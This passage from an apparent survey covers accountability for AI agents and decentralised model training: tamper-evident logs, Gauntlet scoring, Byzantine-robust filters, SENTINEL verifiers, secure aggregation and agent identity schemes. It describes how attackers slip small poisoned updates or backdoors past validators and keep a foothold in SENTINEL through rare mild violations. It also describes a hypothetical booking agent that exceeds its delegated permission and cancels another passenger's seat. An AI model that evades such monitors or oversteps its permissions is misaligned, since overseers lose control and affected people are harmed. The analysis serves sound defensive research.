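| Sources | Hashes of the web pages and documents that the agent had read |
| Software | Hashes of the agent program and its tools |
| Delegation | Any other agent that asked for the action, and the hash of that agent's own record |
| Repair | Whether the booking can be restored, by when, and who handles complaints |

Separate fields for the intended and the executed action show whether the software between the model and the airline altered the command. The sources help an investigator find a web page that contained hidden instructions. The investigator can follow the delegation field from one company's log to another's, but also needs reliable agent identifiers to reach a responsible person.

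Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the record because it can contain private information and because some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. That is a sensible default, but it rules out later audits of the reasoning, which Huang and colleagues designed TRUST to perform.

The researchers tested their recorder by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 actions. A simple chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one, revealed edits and deletions everywhere except in the final record, because no later record contains its hash. Adding the Merkle tree revealed tampering there too. Only the version with published roots exposed a second, conflicting history. Recording an action took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes.

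Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a keyword search of a plain log for the relevant safety check returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct one. However, the researchers invented the incidents and the questions, and compared their log with a very basic one. Their only test on real agents' work replayed 38 actions and measured speed, not whether the records would help in an actual dispute.

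### Traces without remedies

Developers already write a lot about what agents do. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to see which oversight functions a reader could clearly identify. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Traces of the agent's actions were clear in 37 documents. A pause for approval before an important action was clear in 6, an independent check of the result in 4, and a way to undo or repair the effect in 2. Only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action, and it was a general design framework, not a description of a working agent.

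Many of the other documents mentioned these functions without explaining them. Thirty-eight mentioned only part of recovery, such as the agent retrying after an error. Retrying may help the agent finish the task, but it won't restore a cancelled ticket.

The counts cover only what the documents disclose, so some of the systems may have better controls than they appear to. One person did nearly all the coding, and nobody has published a second, independent count. The researchers also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, which may have raised the count for traces. Still, a few doubtful judgements would not explain the gap between 37 and 2.

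Shi and DiFranzo worry that a detailed log can become a substitute for accountability. The travel company's engineers might be able to replay every step of the cancellation and fix the next version of the system, while a second passenger on the same booking knows only that the ticket is gone. The log does little for that passenger unless they also get notice of what happened, an identifier for the record and the name of someone who can restore the booking.

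### False and missing entries

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the entry is true. A validator can log a false score, and a company can record a human approval that never took place. An intruder who controls the machine can write anything from then on, but can't secretly change entries whose roots are already public.

An entry is harder to falsify when another party signs it. If the airline signs its reply and the approver signs the exact cancellation, the company can invent either one only with that signer's help.

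Missing entries are a bigger problem, because an agent that acts without going through the recorder leaves nothing in the log to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim for completeness. The usual remedy is a log-before-act rule, under which the party that carries out an action refuses to do so without proof that the request is in the log. Laurie and colleagues hoped that browsers would apply this rule to certificates, so that certificate authorities would have to log everything they issued.

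The rule works well for joint training because participants can refuse to average in any update that lacks an inclusion proof. An unlogged update then has no effect on honest participants' copies. Agents are harder to cover because they use thousands of outside services, and they can get around the rule through any one that accepts unlogged requests.

The recorder should issue a receipt for a request only after storing the entry where it will survive a crash. If it confirms the request while the entry is still in temporary memory, and the machine then crashes, the action may go ahead with no record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes and measures such a receipt for a single policy decision on a local machine. After acting, the agent should log the outcome separately, so that a request without an outcome is easy to spot.

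The rule can slow agents down or stop them when the log is unavailable. Bindschaedler and colleagues let agents keep working when they can't reach the blockchain, which keeps the service running but gives an intruder more time to rewrite recent entries. They also suggest putting the recorder in sealed hardware, but they haven't built this, and it wouldn't reveal actions taken outside the sealed program.

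### Privacy and deletion

A permanent public log shouldn't hold personal data such as a passenger's name or a patient's record. The keeper can't delete an entry without breaking the proofs, and people may have a legal right to have their data deleted. The simplest solution is to log only commitments and store the data elsewhere.

A plain hash doesn't always hide the data it was computed from. There are only about ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a graphics card can hash all of them within seconds to find a match. Long files such as model updates don't have this problem, and the keeper can protect short ones by adding a random secret before hashing. Valsorda uses a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can verify. If a user asks for deletion, the entry stays in the log, but the server stops supplying the value that connects it to the user's email address.

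Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action's details under a separate key and store the encrypted details outside the log. An auditor investigating 3 actions out of 1,000 gets only those 3 keys. This selective disclosure depends on the operator's cooperation and discretion, since a court that obtains the key for a whole batch of actions can read everything in it. Tool names and times also remain readable in the log, and they may reveal a good deal about a person's habits.

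Destroying a key makes the data unreadable only if the key can't be recovered. The software can recompute an action's key from the batch key, so the operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key, destroy or replace any master secret that could regenerate the batch key, and preserve access to the other actions some other way. The researchers don't claim that this would satisfy European data-protection law.

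Deletion can also destroy evidence. A company whose agent has defrauded someone would benefit if the record became unreadable before the victim noticed. Shi and DiFranzo recommend setting a fixed storage period for each type of action and keeping relevant records longer once a dispute begins. In a network without an operator, several independent key-holders could keep the decryption keys until the period ends, so no single party could erase the evidence early.

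## Tracing and filtering updates to a shared model

A log of a training run can record which key signed each update and whether the validator accepted it, but not what the update did to the model. Participants average the accepted updates, and nobody can tell from the new weights what each sender contributed. To find out, someone has to test the updates separately, either before they are averaged or later from saved copies.

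Who sent an update, what it did to the model, and whether to accept it are separate questions. A signature ties an update to a key, and sometimes to a person, but it doesn't show who did the work, since a participant can copy and sign someone else's update. Measuring an update's effect shows whether it helped, even if the sender is anonymous. Filters decide which updates enter the average, and most compare updates with one another without measuring each one's effect on the model.

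### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B's validator used Gauntlet, a scheme that combines measurement with filtering. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Gauntlet with methods such as Verde, which check that a participant carried out an exact computation. Gauntlet evaluates only the result, so participants can earn more by training on extra data or finding better settings.

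To score participant $p$, the validator measures the model's loss $L$ on a small batch of text $D$, applies the update $\Delta_p$ to a copy of the model, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{score}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p,\, D)$$

A positive score means the update reduced the loss. The factor $\beta$ makes the test step smaller than the real training step, because a single update is noisier than an average of many. With larger steps, scores were more often negative and rankings became inconsistent.

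The validator runs this test twice, once on text that it assigned to the participant for that round and once on randomly chosen text. Suppose an update cuts the loss by 0.012 on the assigned text and by 0.009 on the random text. That is what one would expect from someone who trained on the assignment. If another participant copies the update, it will do about equally well on the copier's own assignment and on random text, because the copier's assignment played no part in the training. The validator records only which of the two gains was larger, as +1 or −1, and keeps a running average:

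$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{score}_p^{\text{assigned}} - \text{score}_p^{\text{random}})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much weight older rounds keep. $\mu_p$ should rise above zero for honest participants and stay near zero for copiers.

Raw scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even when a participant changes nothing. The ranking of participants within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore treats each round as a match and updates each participant's long-running rating with OpenSkill, a system for ranking players of multiplayer games. It multiplies this rating by $\mu_p$ to get the final score, so a copier scores close to zero however good the copied update is.

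Checks that need less computation cover many more participants. The validator confirms that each update arrived on time and in the right format. Participants also send two numbers from each block of their model's weights, which the validator uses to check whether their copy has drifted from its own. A failed check multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it by about three quarters.

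According to *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on rewarding contributors when new identities are free, Gauntlet relies on these separate assignments to deter both copying and registering several times. The defence against multiple registration looks incomplete, because someone with two keys could train one update on both assignments and submit it under each key. Both submissions should do better on their assigned text than on random text, so the validator would also have to compare updates with each other to detect the duplicate.

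Gauntlet's payment rule discourages a simpler form of splitting. It pays each key in proportion to the square of its score, measured from the lowest score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten chips behind one key would earn $10^2 = 100$ shares, while ten keys with one chip each would earn 10 in total. Scores probably rise more slowly than that, and pooling the ten chips earns more than splitting them only if the pooled score is more than $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the score of a single chip.

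### Gauntlet in live use

Lidin and colleagues first ran Gauntlet with real payments to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register. With the standard script, each participant processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but one H100 chip had time to process more. The average included updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants, all weighted equally.

The finished model did about as well as one that the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps, with 15 simulated participants each processing the standard 400,000 tokens per step. Both models scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the open run's model scored 71.4 per cent and the conventional one 71.9. The open run's loss fell faster in the first half of training, which suggests that participants did extra work because they were paid for it. However,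 the two models may have been trained on different amounts of text. The conventional model used 120 billion tokens. The open run's total can only be estimated at between 100 and 200 billion, because nobody could measure how much text each participant processed.

The validator scored only five participants per round, so most updates entered the average based on their senders' earlier records. If 25 participants are active and the validator picks five at random, each has an 11 per cent chance of going ten rounds without being scored. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could send one destructive update before its score drops, and that some malicious behaviour might never affect the score. To limit the damage from a single huge update, they rescaled all updates to the same length before averaging. They then used only the sign of each averaged number, so every weight moved up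 or down by the same small step.

They also simulated three participants. One that trained on twice the usual text rose in the ratings, and another that had fallen three steps behind the shared model dropped. These are useful checks of the scoring, but neither of these two participants was trying to cheat.

Covenant-72B applied the same method to a model 60 times larger, with a few changes. Lidin and colleagues let participants' assigned texts overlap. This probably makes copying harder to detect, because a copied update may include some training on the copier's own assignment. The organisers also kept slightly more participants active than the average could include, so that they could quickly replace anyone who dropped out or scored badly.

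Both runs depended on a central source of scores. In the smaller one, the validator with the largest stake supplied the official checkpoints and the list of the top 15. The method also requires all participants to hold the same model. In an earlier version, participants' copies drifted apart, and the team couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the copies. Gauntlet would therefore fit poorly with a design in which neighbours mix their weights instead of sharing one model.

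### Dividing the credit

Because Gauntlet tests each update alone, it can credit the same improvement twice. Suppose A and B trained on the same text, and either update alone reduces the loss by 10 units, but the two together also reduce it by only 10. Gauntlet would credit A and B with 10 each. Measuring how much the loss would rise without each update gives the opposite error. A and B would each get 0 credit, because the remaining update still provides the full reduction.

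The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, imagines the participants joining one at a time and averages what each one adds over all possible orders. If A joins first, A adds 10 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, the figures swap. Each therefore gets 5, and the credits add up to the true gain. For $n$ participants the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

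where $\pi$ runs over all orders, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the group that joins before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the gain from a group's updates taken together.

Twenty participants can join in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. Many of these orders involve the same groups, but there are still $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, groups to test. At one second per test, dividing the credit for a single 20-minute round of Covenant-72B would take 12 days. Valuing whole datasets this way takes even more computation, because an exact calculation needs a separate training run for every group.

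The research agenda *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) calls exact Shapley calculation "prohibitively expensive". It recommends approximations such as NESTLE, which traces gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) to rank data by its contribution. It also predicts that valuations computed in batches will become obsolete once systems train on continuous streams of live data.

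Shapley values don't solve the problem of multiple identities either. If B registers a second key and submits the same update again, three identical updates share the 10 units. B then collects 6.67 instead of 5, and A's credit falls to 3.33.

Crediting people in the order they contribute takes less computation. *Who Moved the Frontier?* describes a contest, devised by Abernethy and Frongillo, in which participants improve a published model one after another. When the organisers reveal the test answers, each participant earns the amount by which their update reduced the loss, or forfeits part of a deposit if it increased the loss. The payments add up to the total improvement. Under this scheme, however, A would get all 10 units merely for arriving before B, and participants in a joint training round submit at the same time, so there is no natural order.

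### Averages, medians and clipping

Measuring every update may be too slow, so many filters only compare the updates with one another. A single Byzantine participant can control a plain average, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same is true of any other weighted sum that includes every participant's update.

Suppose four honest participants send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one weight, and a fifth sends 50. The average is 10.8, but the median is still 1.0. A network can take the median for each weight separately. It can also cap each update at the median size before averaging. Here the cap is 1.0, so the values become 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.98.

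Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one complete update that lies close to many others. If up to $f$ of $n$ participants may be Byzantine, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances from its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. In the example, $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each score uses two neighbours. For an update of 1.0, these are the other 1.0, at distance 0, and either 1.1 or 0.9, at distance 0.1, which gives a score of 0.01. The updates of 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02 each, and 50 scores about 4,792, so Krum picks 1.0.

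Two attackers working together can defeat a rule that chooses the update closest to all the others. One sends an enormous update that moves the group's centre far away, and the other sends an update at that new centre. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates.

Krum needs $n$ to exceed $2f+2$, so with 20 participants it can tolerate at most eight attackers. Blanchard and colleagues' proof also requires honest updates to be quite accurate. With 20 participants and four attackers, it requires their typical error to be less than about a tenth of the length of the true gradient. Participants can reduce the error by training on more text per round. Choosing only one update also wastes everyone else's work, although the researchers describe repeating the selection to use several.

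Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, propose centred clipping, which starts from an estimate $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update $x_i$ can pull it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

With a starting estimate $v=1.0$ and a limit $\tau$ of 0.2, the update of 50 is treated as differing from $v$ by only 0.2, and the result is 1.04. If the starting estimate is poor, the network can repeat the step. Starting from 0, five passes reach 0.98. The computation grows in proportion to the number of participants, while Krum has to compare every pair of updates.

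### Small updates that pass every filter

These rules work well against an update of 50 because it is far from the others. For a weight that the honest participants' data barely affect, their updates might be −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, which is noise around zero. The attacker can then send 0.02, the same value as one of the honest participants.

| Rule | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 |
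|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates only | 1.0 | 0 |
| Plain average | 10.8 | 0.004 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Krum, allowing for one attacker | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Cap at the median size, then average | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Centred clipping, limit 0.2 | 1.04 (starting from 1.0) | 0.004 (starting from 0) |

None of these rules rejects the harmful update, and the median and Krum give the attacker more influence than plain averaging does. If the honest values keep this spread and nothing in the honest data pulls the weight back, 1,000 such rounds shift the weight by 4 with plain averaging, 10 with the median and 20 with Krum.

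Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every rule that treats each round separately, including the median and Krum. An attacker can keep the model away from the best solution however long training lasts. In their image-recognition tests, such an attack reduced accuracy under every robust rule they tried, including centred clipping on its own.

The remedy is to average each participant's updates over time before comparing participants. Averaging over 100 rounds shrinks independent noise in honest updates by a factor of ten. In the example, the typical honest value falls from about 0.016 to 0.0016, while the attacker's steady 0.02 stays the same and stands out. Combined with centred clipping, this averaging provably allows training to converge when the share of attackers is limited.

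The proof assumes that the attackers are the same participants throughout. The researchers show that no rule, with or without memory, can guarantee convergence if different participants can be malicious in each round. They suggest registering everyone in advance, perhaps with identification, to stop attackers from switching identities. An open network where anyone can create new keys for free lacks that protection.

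Measuring the loss can also miss a backdoor. An attacker can train honestly on the assigned text and add a small backdoor, and the update may still earn a high rating unless the validator's test text happens to trigger it. Robust averaging and Gauntlet both work best against attacks that make the model visibly worse.

### When honest participants hold different data

The participants in Covenant-72B drew their text from a common pool, so honest updates should look similar. Hospitals training a shared model have different patients, so their honest updates may differ. Suppose four of them rarely see a certain disease and send 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0 for a weight that helps to recognise it. A fifth, which specialises in the disease, sends 5. The median and Krum both return 0, discarding the information that only the specialist could supply. The numbers alone don't distinguish the specialist from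 an attacker.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that these rules can fail on varied data even without attackers. In one of their tests, half of the handwritten digits belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Updates based on the two most common digits clustered together, so the median and Krum kept choosing them, and the model learned only those two digits. The researchers say these rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, but warn against using them on unbalanced datasets or language tasks.

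*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly modified version of Krum that works as long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. The squared error of the result is at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. With four attackers among 20 participants, $\kappa$ is 8, so the result may be up to about 2.8 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is. With nine attackers, it may be up to 5.7 times as far. Training on more text per round makes honest updates from similar data converge, but it doesn't remove differences that come from having different patients. The guarantee therefore remains loose where the data are most varied.

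Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, cites a method that doesn't require every machine to access all the data. Its proof covers up to 9.09 per cent Byzantine participants, a much smaller share than Krum tolerates. Long also objects that convergence proofs can mean little in practice, since attackers have rendered models effectively useless even when they satisfied such proofs.

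Measuring the effect of an update could keep the specialist hospital's contribution from being filtered out, but only if the test data include enough cases of the disease. Somebody has to choose those data, and a validator without access to patient records may not have any.

### SENTINEL and models split by layers

The filters described so far compare updates from participants who each hold the whole model. Large models often don't fit on a volunteer's machine, so the network divides them into groups of layers, called stages. One machine computes the first stage and passes its activations to a machine with the next, and so on to the last stage. The gradients then travel back along the same route. Several machines usually hold copies of each stage and process different text.

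Long points out that methods for filtering complete updates don't carry over to split models. A false activation in stage 3 affects every later stage, so an honest machine in stage 7 may appear to be at fault. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing trusted verifier nodes between the stages to address this. Long and the SENTINEL team all work at Pluralis, which trains models in this way.

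A verifier keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the current average across the stage's machines. It keeps a similar average for the gradients, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the factors. When a machine sends new activations, the verifier measures how far they lie from the running average in four ways, one of which is the share of numbers with the wrong sign. It flags the machine if any of the four distances is too large.

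The distance that counts as too large changes during training, so the verifier sets its thresholds from the past 100 steps. For each measure, it calculates the median distance and the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. If the median is 1.0 and the quartiles are 0.8 and 1.2, the gap is 0.4. With the usual multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags distances that differ from the median by at least $1.5\times0.4 = 0.6$. It then adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 per cent.

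A machine that exceeds a threshold by a factor of 100 is banned immediately. Milder violations earn a strike, and five strikes lead to a ban. One strike expires after 100 consecutive clean steps, so an honest machine can recover from an occasional odd result. However, a machine could also commit a mild violation about once every hundred steps and stay in the network forever. The damage should be limited, because the verifier instructs later stages to ignore the affected batch when they look for the machine responsible, and sends back its stored average in place of the corrupted gradients.

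Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 90 per cent for SENTINEL. F1 combines the share of banned machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that SENTINEL caught. Most of their tests used a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. F1 exceeded 90 per cent in 16 of 24 tests that each used one kind of attack. It was zero in four, because SENTINEL missed every machine that reversed its gradients or randomly flipped some of their signs.

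The attacks that SENTINEL missed did relatively little harm, leaving the model with a loss of 3.89 to 3.99, compared with 3.82 for an unattacked run. This agrees with the researchers' proof that attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can distort the result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. Sending only zeros as activations, which SENTINEL always caught, drove the loss to 11.8 in a run without checks.

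Scores were lower in harder tests. When three of the eight machines in each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, F1 was 87 to 90 per cent. In the largest test, with 4 billion weights and 176 machines, F1 was 79.6 per cent. SENTINEL caught about 69 per cent of the attackers in that test, and the loss ended at 3.71, compared with 3.67 without attacks. In one test on a 1.2-billion-weight model, over 60 per cent of the machines it banned were honest. The headline figure of 90 per cent is fair for many single attacks on the small model but too high for mixed attacks and larger models.

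SENTINEL caught all the attackers that knew the method, kept a matching running average and drifted slowly towards a chosen target. It also worked with up to 60 per cent of the malicious machines acting together, but false alarms rose sharply above that level. All of this evidence comes from controlled experiments in which the researchers planted the attackers themselves, including one experiment on 128 rented cloud machines.

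The method also relies on several assumptions:

- **Honest verifiers.** All traffic between stages passes through the verifier nodes. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's coordinator to run them, at about 15 cents an hour each compared with $1.21 for a machine that does the training. If volunteers ran them instead, the network would need an authentication system, which the researchers leave to future work.
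- **An honest start.** Only honest machines take part in the warm-up, which lasted for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps in the main tests. Trusted machines also have to handle the first and last layers.
- **An honest majority in every stage.** Attackers make up less than half of the machines at each stage, since otherwise they could shift the running average itself.

An honest majority across the network doesn't guarantee one in every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a network can tolerate if it assigns machines to stages at random. With 16 stages of 16 machines and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 19 attackers out of 256. With 16 stages of eight machines, the layout used in most of their tests, the formula gives no guarantee. The bound is cautious, so the real risk may be much lower, but the tests avoided the problem by fixing the number of attackers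 in each stage.

An alternative is to have two machines do every piece of work and compare the results. This would catch every attack in the tests, according to the researchers, but would halve the training speed. SENTINEL provides most of the protection at nearly full speed by letting one party watch all the traffic and ban participants. That is a reasonable trade-off for a company that coordinates volunteers, but it restores much of the central operator's role.

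### Updates that nobody can see

Hospitals may refuse to share even their updates, because an update can reveal information about the records used to compute it. Secure aggregation lets a server compute the total of the updates without access to any individual one. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three hospitals have updates of 3, 5 and 7. The first and second share the number 20, the first and third share 11, and the second and third share 4. They send

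$$3+20+11=34, \qquad 5-20+4=-11, \qquad 7-11-4=-8$$

These add up to 15, which is also 3 + 5 + 7, but each number on its own tells the server nothing.

This protection prevents the server from using most of the methods above. The server can still check who signed each masked update, but it can't measure an update's effect on the loss, take the median of the updates or find an update's nearest neighbours. If the total turns out to be harmful, the server can't identify which participant caused the harm, only who took part.

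Karimireddy and colleagues say that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation. It needs only the sum of the clipped updates, so each participant could clip their own update against the previous round's public result and then mask it. A dishonest participant would skip the clipping, so the network would also need something like a zero-knowledge proof that each masked update stays within the limit. Even with that proof, clipping would limit the damage from a harmful update but not identify who sent it.

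Another compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and filter the group totals. With 100 participants in groups of ten, each update stays hidden among ten, and a bad total leaves ten suspects. If the network reshuffles the groups every round, a persistent attacker will be in every bad group. On average, fewer than one of the nine innocent suspects would share the attacker's group again in the next round. But removing a bad group throws away nine honest updates, and smaller groups give less privacy.

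Participants could also publish a commitment to their unmasked update and open it for an agreed investigator if the model later misbehaves. This would keep updates private in ordinary rounds while still letting the investigator trace the harm. Participants would have to keep their old updates and prove that each commitment matches the masked update. The case made here for grouping and delayed opening is based on reasoning rather than tests, and either could be difficult to use with real models and hospitals.

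Even access to every update would not rule out hidden harm. For certain kinds of model, cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

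## Tracing an agent's action to someone responsible

A hidden behaviour that gets past every filter does its harm later, when someone runs the finished model, perhaps inside an agent that can spend money or cancel bookings. The victim needs to find a person or company that can put things right. That takes a chain of records linking the action to the agent, the agent to the permission it used, and the permission to the principal who gave it. If several agents worked on the job, someone also has to find out which one made the mistake, because the agent that took the final step may have been acting on another's error.

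### From a cancelled ticket to a person

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to cancel her seat on a flight. The assistant passes the job to a travel company's booking agent, which cancels the whole booking, including her colleague Ben's seat. Ben wants compensation, and at first his only evidence is the airline's record of the cancellation.

The airline has to establish which running copy, or instance, of the booking agent sent the command. The model's name isn't enough because, as Hu and Rong note, one model can power thousands of agents that behave differently. Each instance needs its own identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a public key. The holder of the matching private key can prove control of the identifier without a central registrar. The paper argues that email-style accounts suit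 agents badly, since people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms with no common registrar. If the booking agent signed its command, the airline can show which identifier it came from, but if twenty copies shared a key, the signature only narrows the search to those twenty.

An identifier that anyone can create for free reveals little about who is behind it, so the agent also needs a credential. This is a statement signed by a trusted issuer, for example that a particular travel company runs the agent with this key. A registry lists the issuers' public keys and any credentials they have withdrawn. It has to keep old entries with their dates, because Ben needs to know whether the credential was valid when the agent cancelled his seat.

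Ramil and colleagues propose putting the registry on a blockchain. Each agent's identity would include a hash of its model and measurements of its usual behaviour. A published hash can't show which model is running, and the researchers leave out sealed hardware so that the scheme works on more machines. The scheme therefore relies on the behavioural measurements to detect a swapped model. The researchers support the scheme with proofs that depend on stated assumptions.

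The next link is the delegation, a signed permission stating what the agent may do, for whom, within what budget and until when. Ramil and colleagues list three ways for an agent to exceed it: taking an action nobody permitted, overspending, or continuing after the permission expires. In a chain of agents, each should be able to pass on no more permission than it received. Ana's permission covered only her own seat. Her assistant widened it if it told the booking agent to cancel "the booking", but if the assistant passed the permission on unchanged, the booking agent exceeded it. Signed delegations at every step would let Ben tell which of these happened, and would have let the airline refuse the command in either case. Zhu and colleagues count this among the main unsolved trust problems of open agent networks, where each agent in the chain may have a different owner and there is no common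 set of permissions.

Finally, someone must be able to connect the key that signed a delegation to a legal name. A public register can make this connection for the travel company, but a public link between Ana's name and her assistant's key would let every shop and website track her.

### What each kind of accountability gives the victim

Tracing isn't the only way to hold agents to account. Ben's case shows how the alternatives differ.

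| Basis | What it requires | What Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Records of the agent's actions that others can read | Proof of what happened, but nobody to claim against |
| Reputation | A lasting public identity with a track record | A chance to warn other customers |
| Stake | A deposit that the operator pays in before the agent acts | Money up to the size of the deposit, if someone upholds his claim |
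| Legal identification | A path from the action to a person or company | Someone to take to court |

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that only tracing an agent's action to someone responsible gives victims of fraud, injury or broken contracts a legal remedy. People can watch an anonymous agent closely and still have nobody to sue, and giving it a bad reputation doesn't repay anyone. Rules and technical limits can block some harmful actions in advance, but the harm they miss still has to be traced afterwards. They want tracing to be possible only through legal process, so that an agent's owner stays anonymous unless something goes wrong.

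This is convincing for transparency and reputation, but their comparison leaves out stake, the collateral that Ramil and colleagues want operators to commit before their agents act. If the travel company had deposited $1,000 and a new ticket cost Ben $600, an arbitrator could repay him without learning who runs the company. If missing the flight cost him a $50,000 contract, the deposit would cover only 2 per cent of his loss. Legal identification therefore matters most when the damage is large or in dispute. Even then, liability law determines whether the person at the end of the chain has to pay.

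The weak point of legal identification is the straw principal, a real person whose name is attached to somebody else's agents. The instigator may have paid or threatened this person, or stolen their identity. Every signature is genuine, and the trace correctly ends at someone who may know nothing about the agent and have no money. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, because every earlier system of real-name registration produced one. Their design checks a person's identity only once, so a single straw can cover any number of agents. To reach the instigator, investigators would need ordinary detective work, such as finding out who paid the straw. A fresh face check for each agent would make straws more expensive to use, but honest users would also have to go through it.

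### An identity in two halves

He and colleagues describe a national identity system for agents in China. It splits the link between Ana and her agent into two parts and gives each to a different government body, an arrangement they call split-knowledge binding. All four authors work for organisations involved in the system, including the one that leads its operation, so their account is first-hand but not independent. They wrote it before the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and it contains no operating data, so the case for the system rests on its design.

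Ana would register her assistant as follows:

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry checks her identity and her face. It tells SIC only that she is a real person and supplies a reference number. The number stays the same whenever she deals with SIC, but the ministry gives any other organisation a different one.
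3. SIC gives Ana an identifier without learning her name. She installs SIC's software next to her assistant and registers the assistant's public key.
4. SIC issues a credential that ties this key to her identifier.

When the assistant contacts an airline that requires accountability, the software produces a fresh proof from the credential. The airline can confirm that a verified person is responsible for the agent, but can't tell who. It keeps the proof in case of a dispute.

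The ministry can match the reference number to Ana's name but doesn't know that she has an agent. SIC can match the number to the agent but doesn't know her name. The body that runs China's internet addresses gives the agent a public address and holds neither half of the link between Ana and the agent. Companies follow the same procedure, except that a state register of organisations checks their identity.

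Ben can't combine the two pieces of information himself, so he has to persuade the authorities to open a case. A legal authority then orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number. It separately orders the ministry to say whose number it is, and only that legal authority sees both answers.

This has advantages over a single list of agents and owners. The airline has no names to leak or sell, a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half the link, and an official who wants to identify somebody improperly has to go through two agencies that may each keep a record. But if Ana's assistant starts further agents that use the same software, they share its key, and nobody can tell from the signatures which one acted. Tracing an action that involves neither a proof nor a signature requires conventional evidence.

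### The privacy objection

Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier prevents that state from ordering them to cooperate. He and colleagues concede this and several related weaknesses. The system doesn't notify people when the authorities identify them. Each agency can log its own half of a trace, but no outside body can currently combine the logs to check whether the traces were lawful, because that would reveal the names of the people traced. SIC can also see which agents belong to the same person and build a profile of their activities, and a single order to the ministry would attach a name to that profile.

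Owners lose some privacy even without the state's involvement. Each agent has one public address, so businesses that compare their records can follow it from site to site. They won't find its owner's name in the identity system, but they may be able to work out who the owner is if the agent books all of one household's appointments.

He and colleagues accept that threshold cryptography would resist abuse better than their own design. Seven key-holders could each have a share of the power to reveal a name, with any five needed to use it, so four corrupt key-holders would learn nothing, whatever orders they received. He and colleagues object that this requires managing keys on a national scale, that a legitimate trace fails if too few key-holders are available, and that the state would appoint the key-holders anyway. The last objection is weaker for a network without an operator, which could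 choose key-holders in several countries so that no one government could compel five of them. Spreading key-holders across countries would also make it harder for Ben to get an answer.

Users of the European Union's digital wallet decide what to disclose each time they use it. That protects them from the state as well as from companies, but a user whose agent has defrauded someone can refuse to disclose anything.

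He and his colleagues recommend their approach only where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and where courts really constrain the tracing authority. Where courts don't, they advise against deploying it. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions, though that question matters most to the people who would register. They also expect the system to stop at borders, because countries have no agreements yet to recognise each other's agent identities. If Ben's airline, Ana and the travel company are in three different countries, his trace may stall at the first border.

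### Agents that never register

Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary under current law, and services may accept agents without a credential. The pressure to register therefore depends on how many services require one. If every airline and bank required one, an unregistered agent could not cancel a ticket or move money between accounts, but it could still post messages, use open websites and trade on public blockchains.

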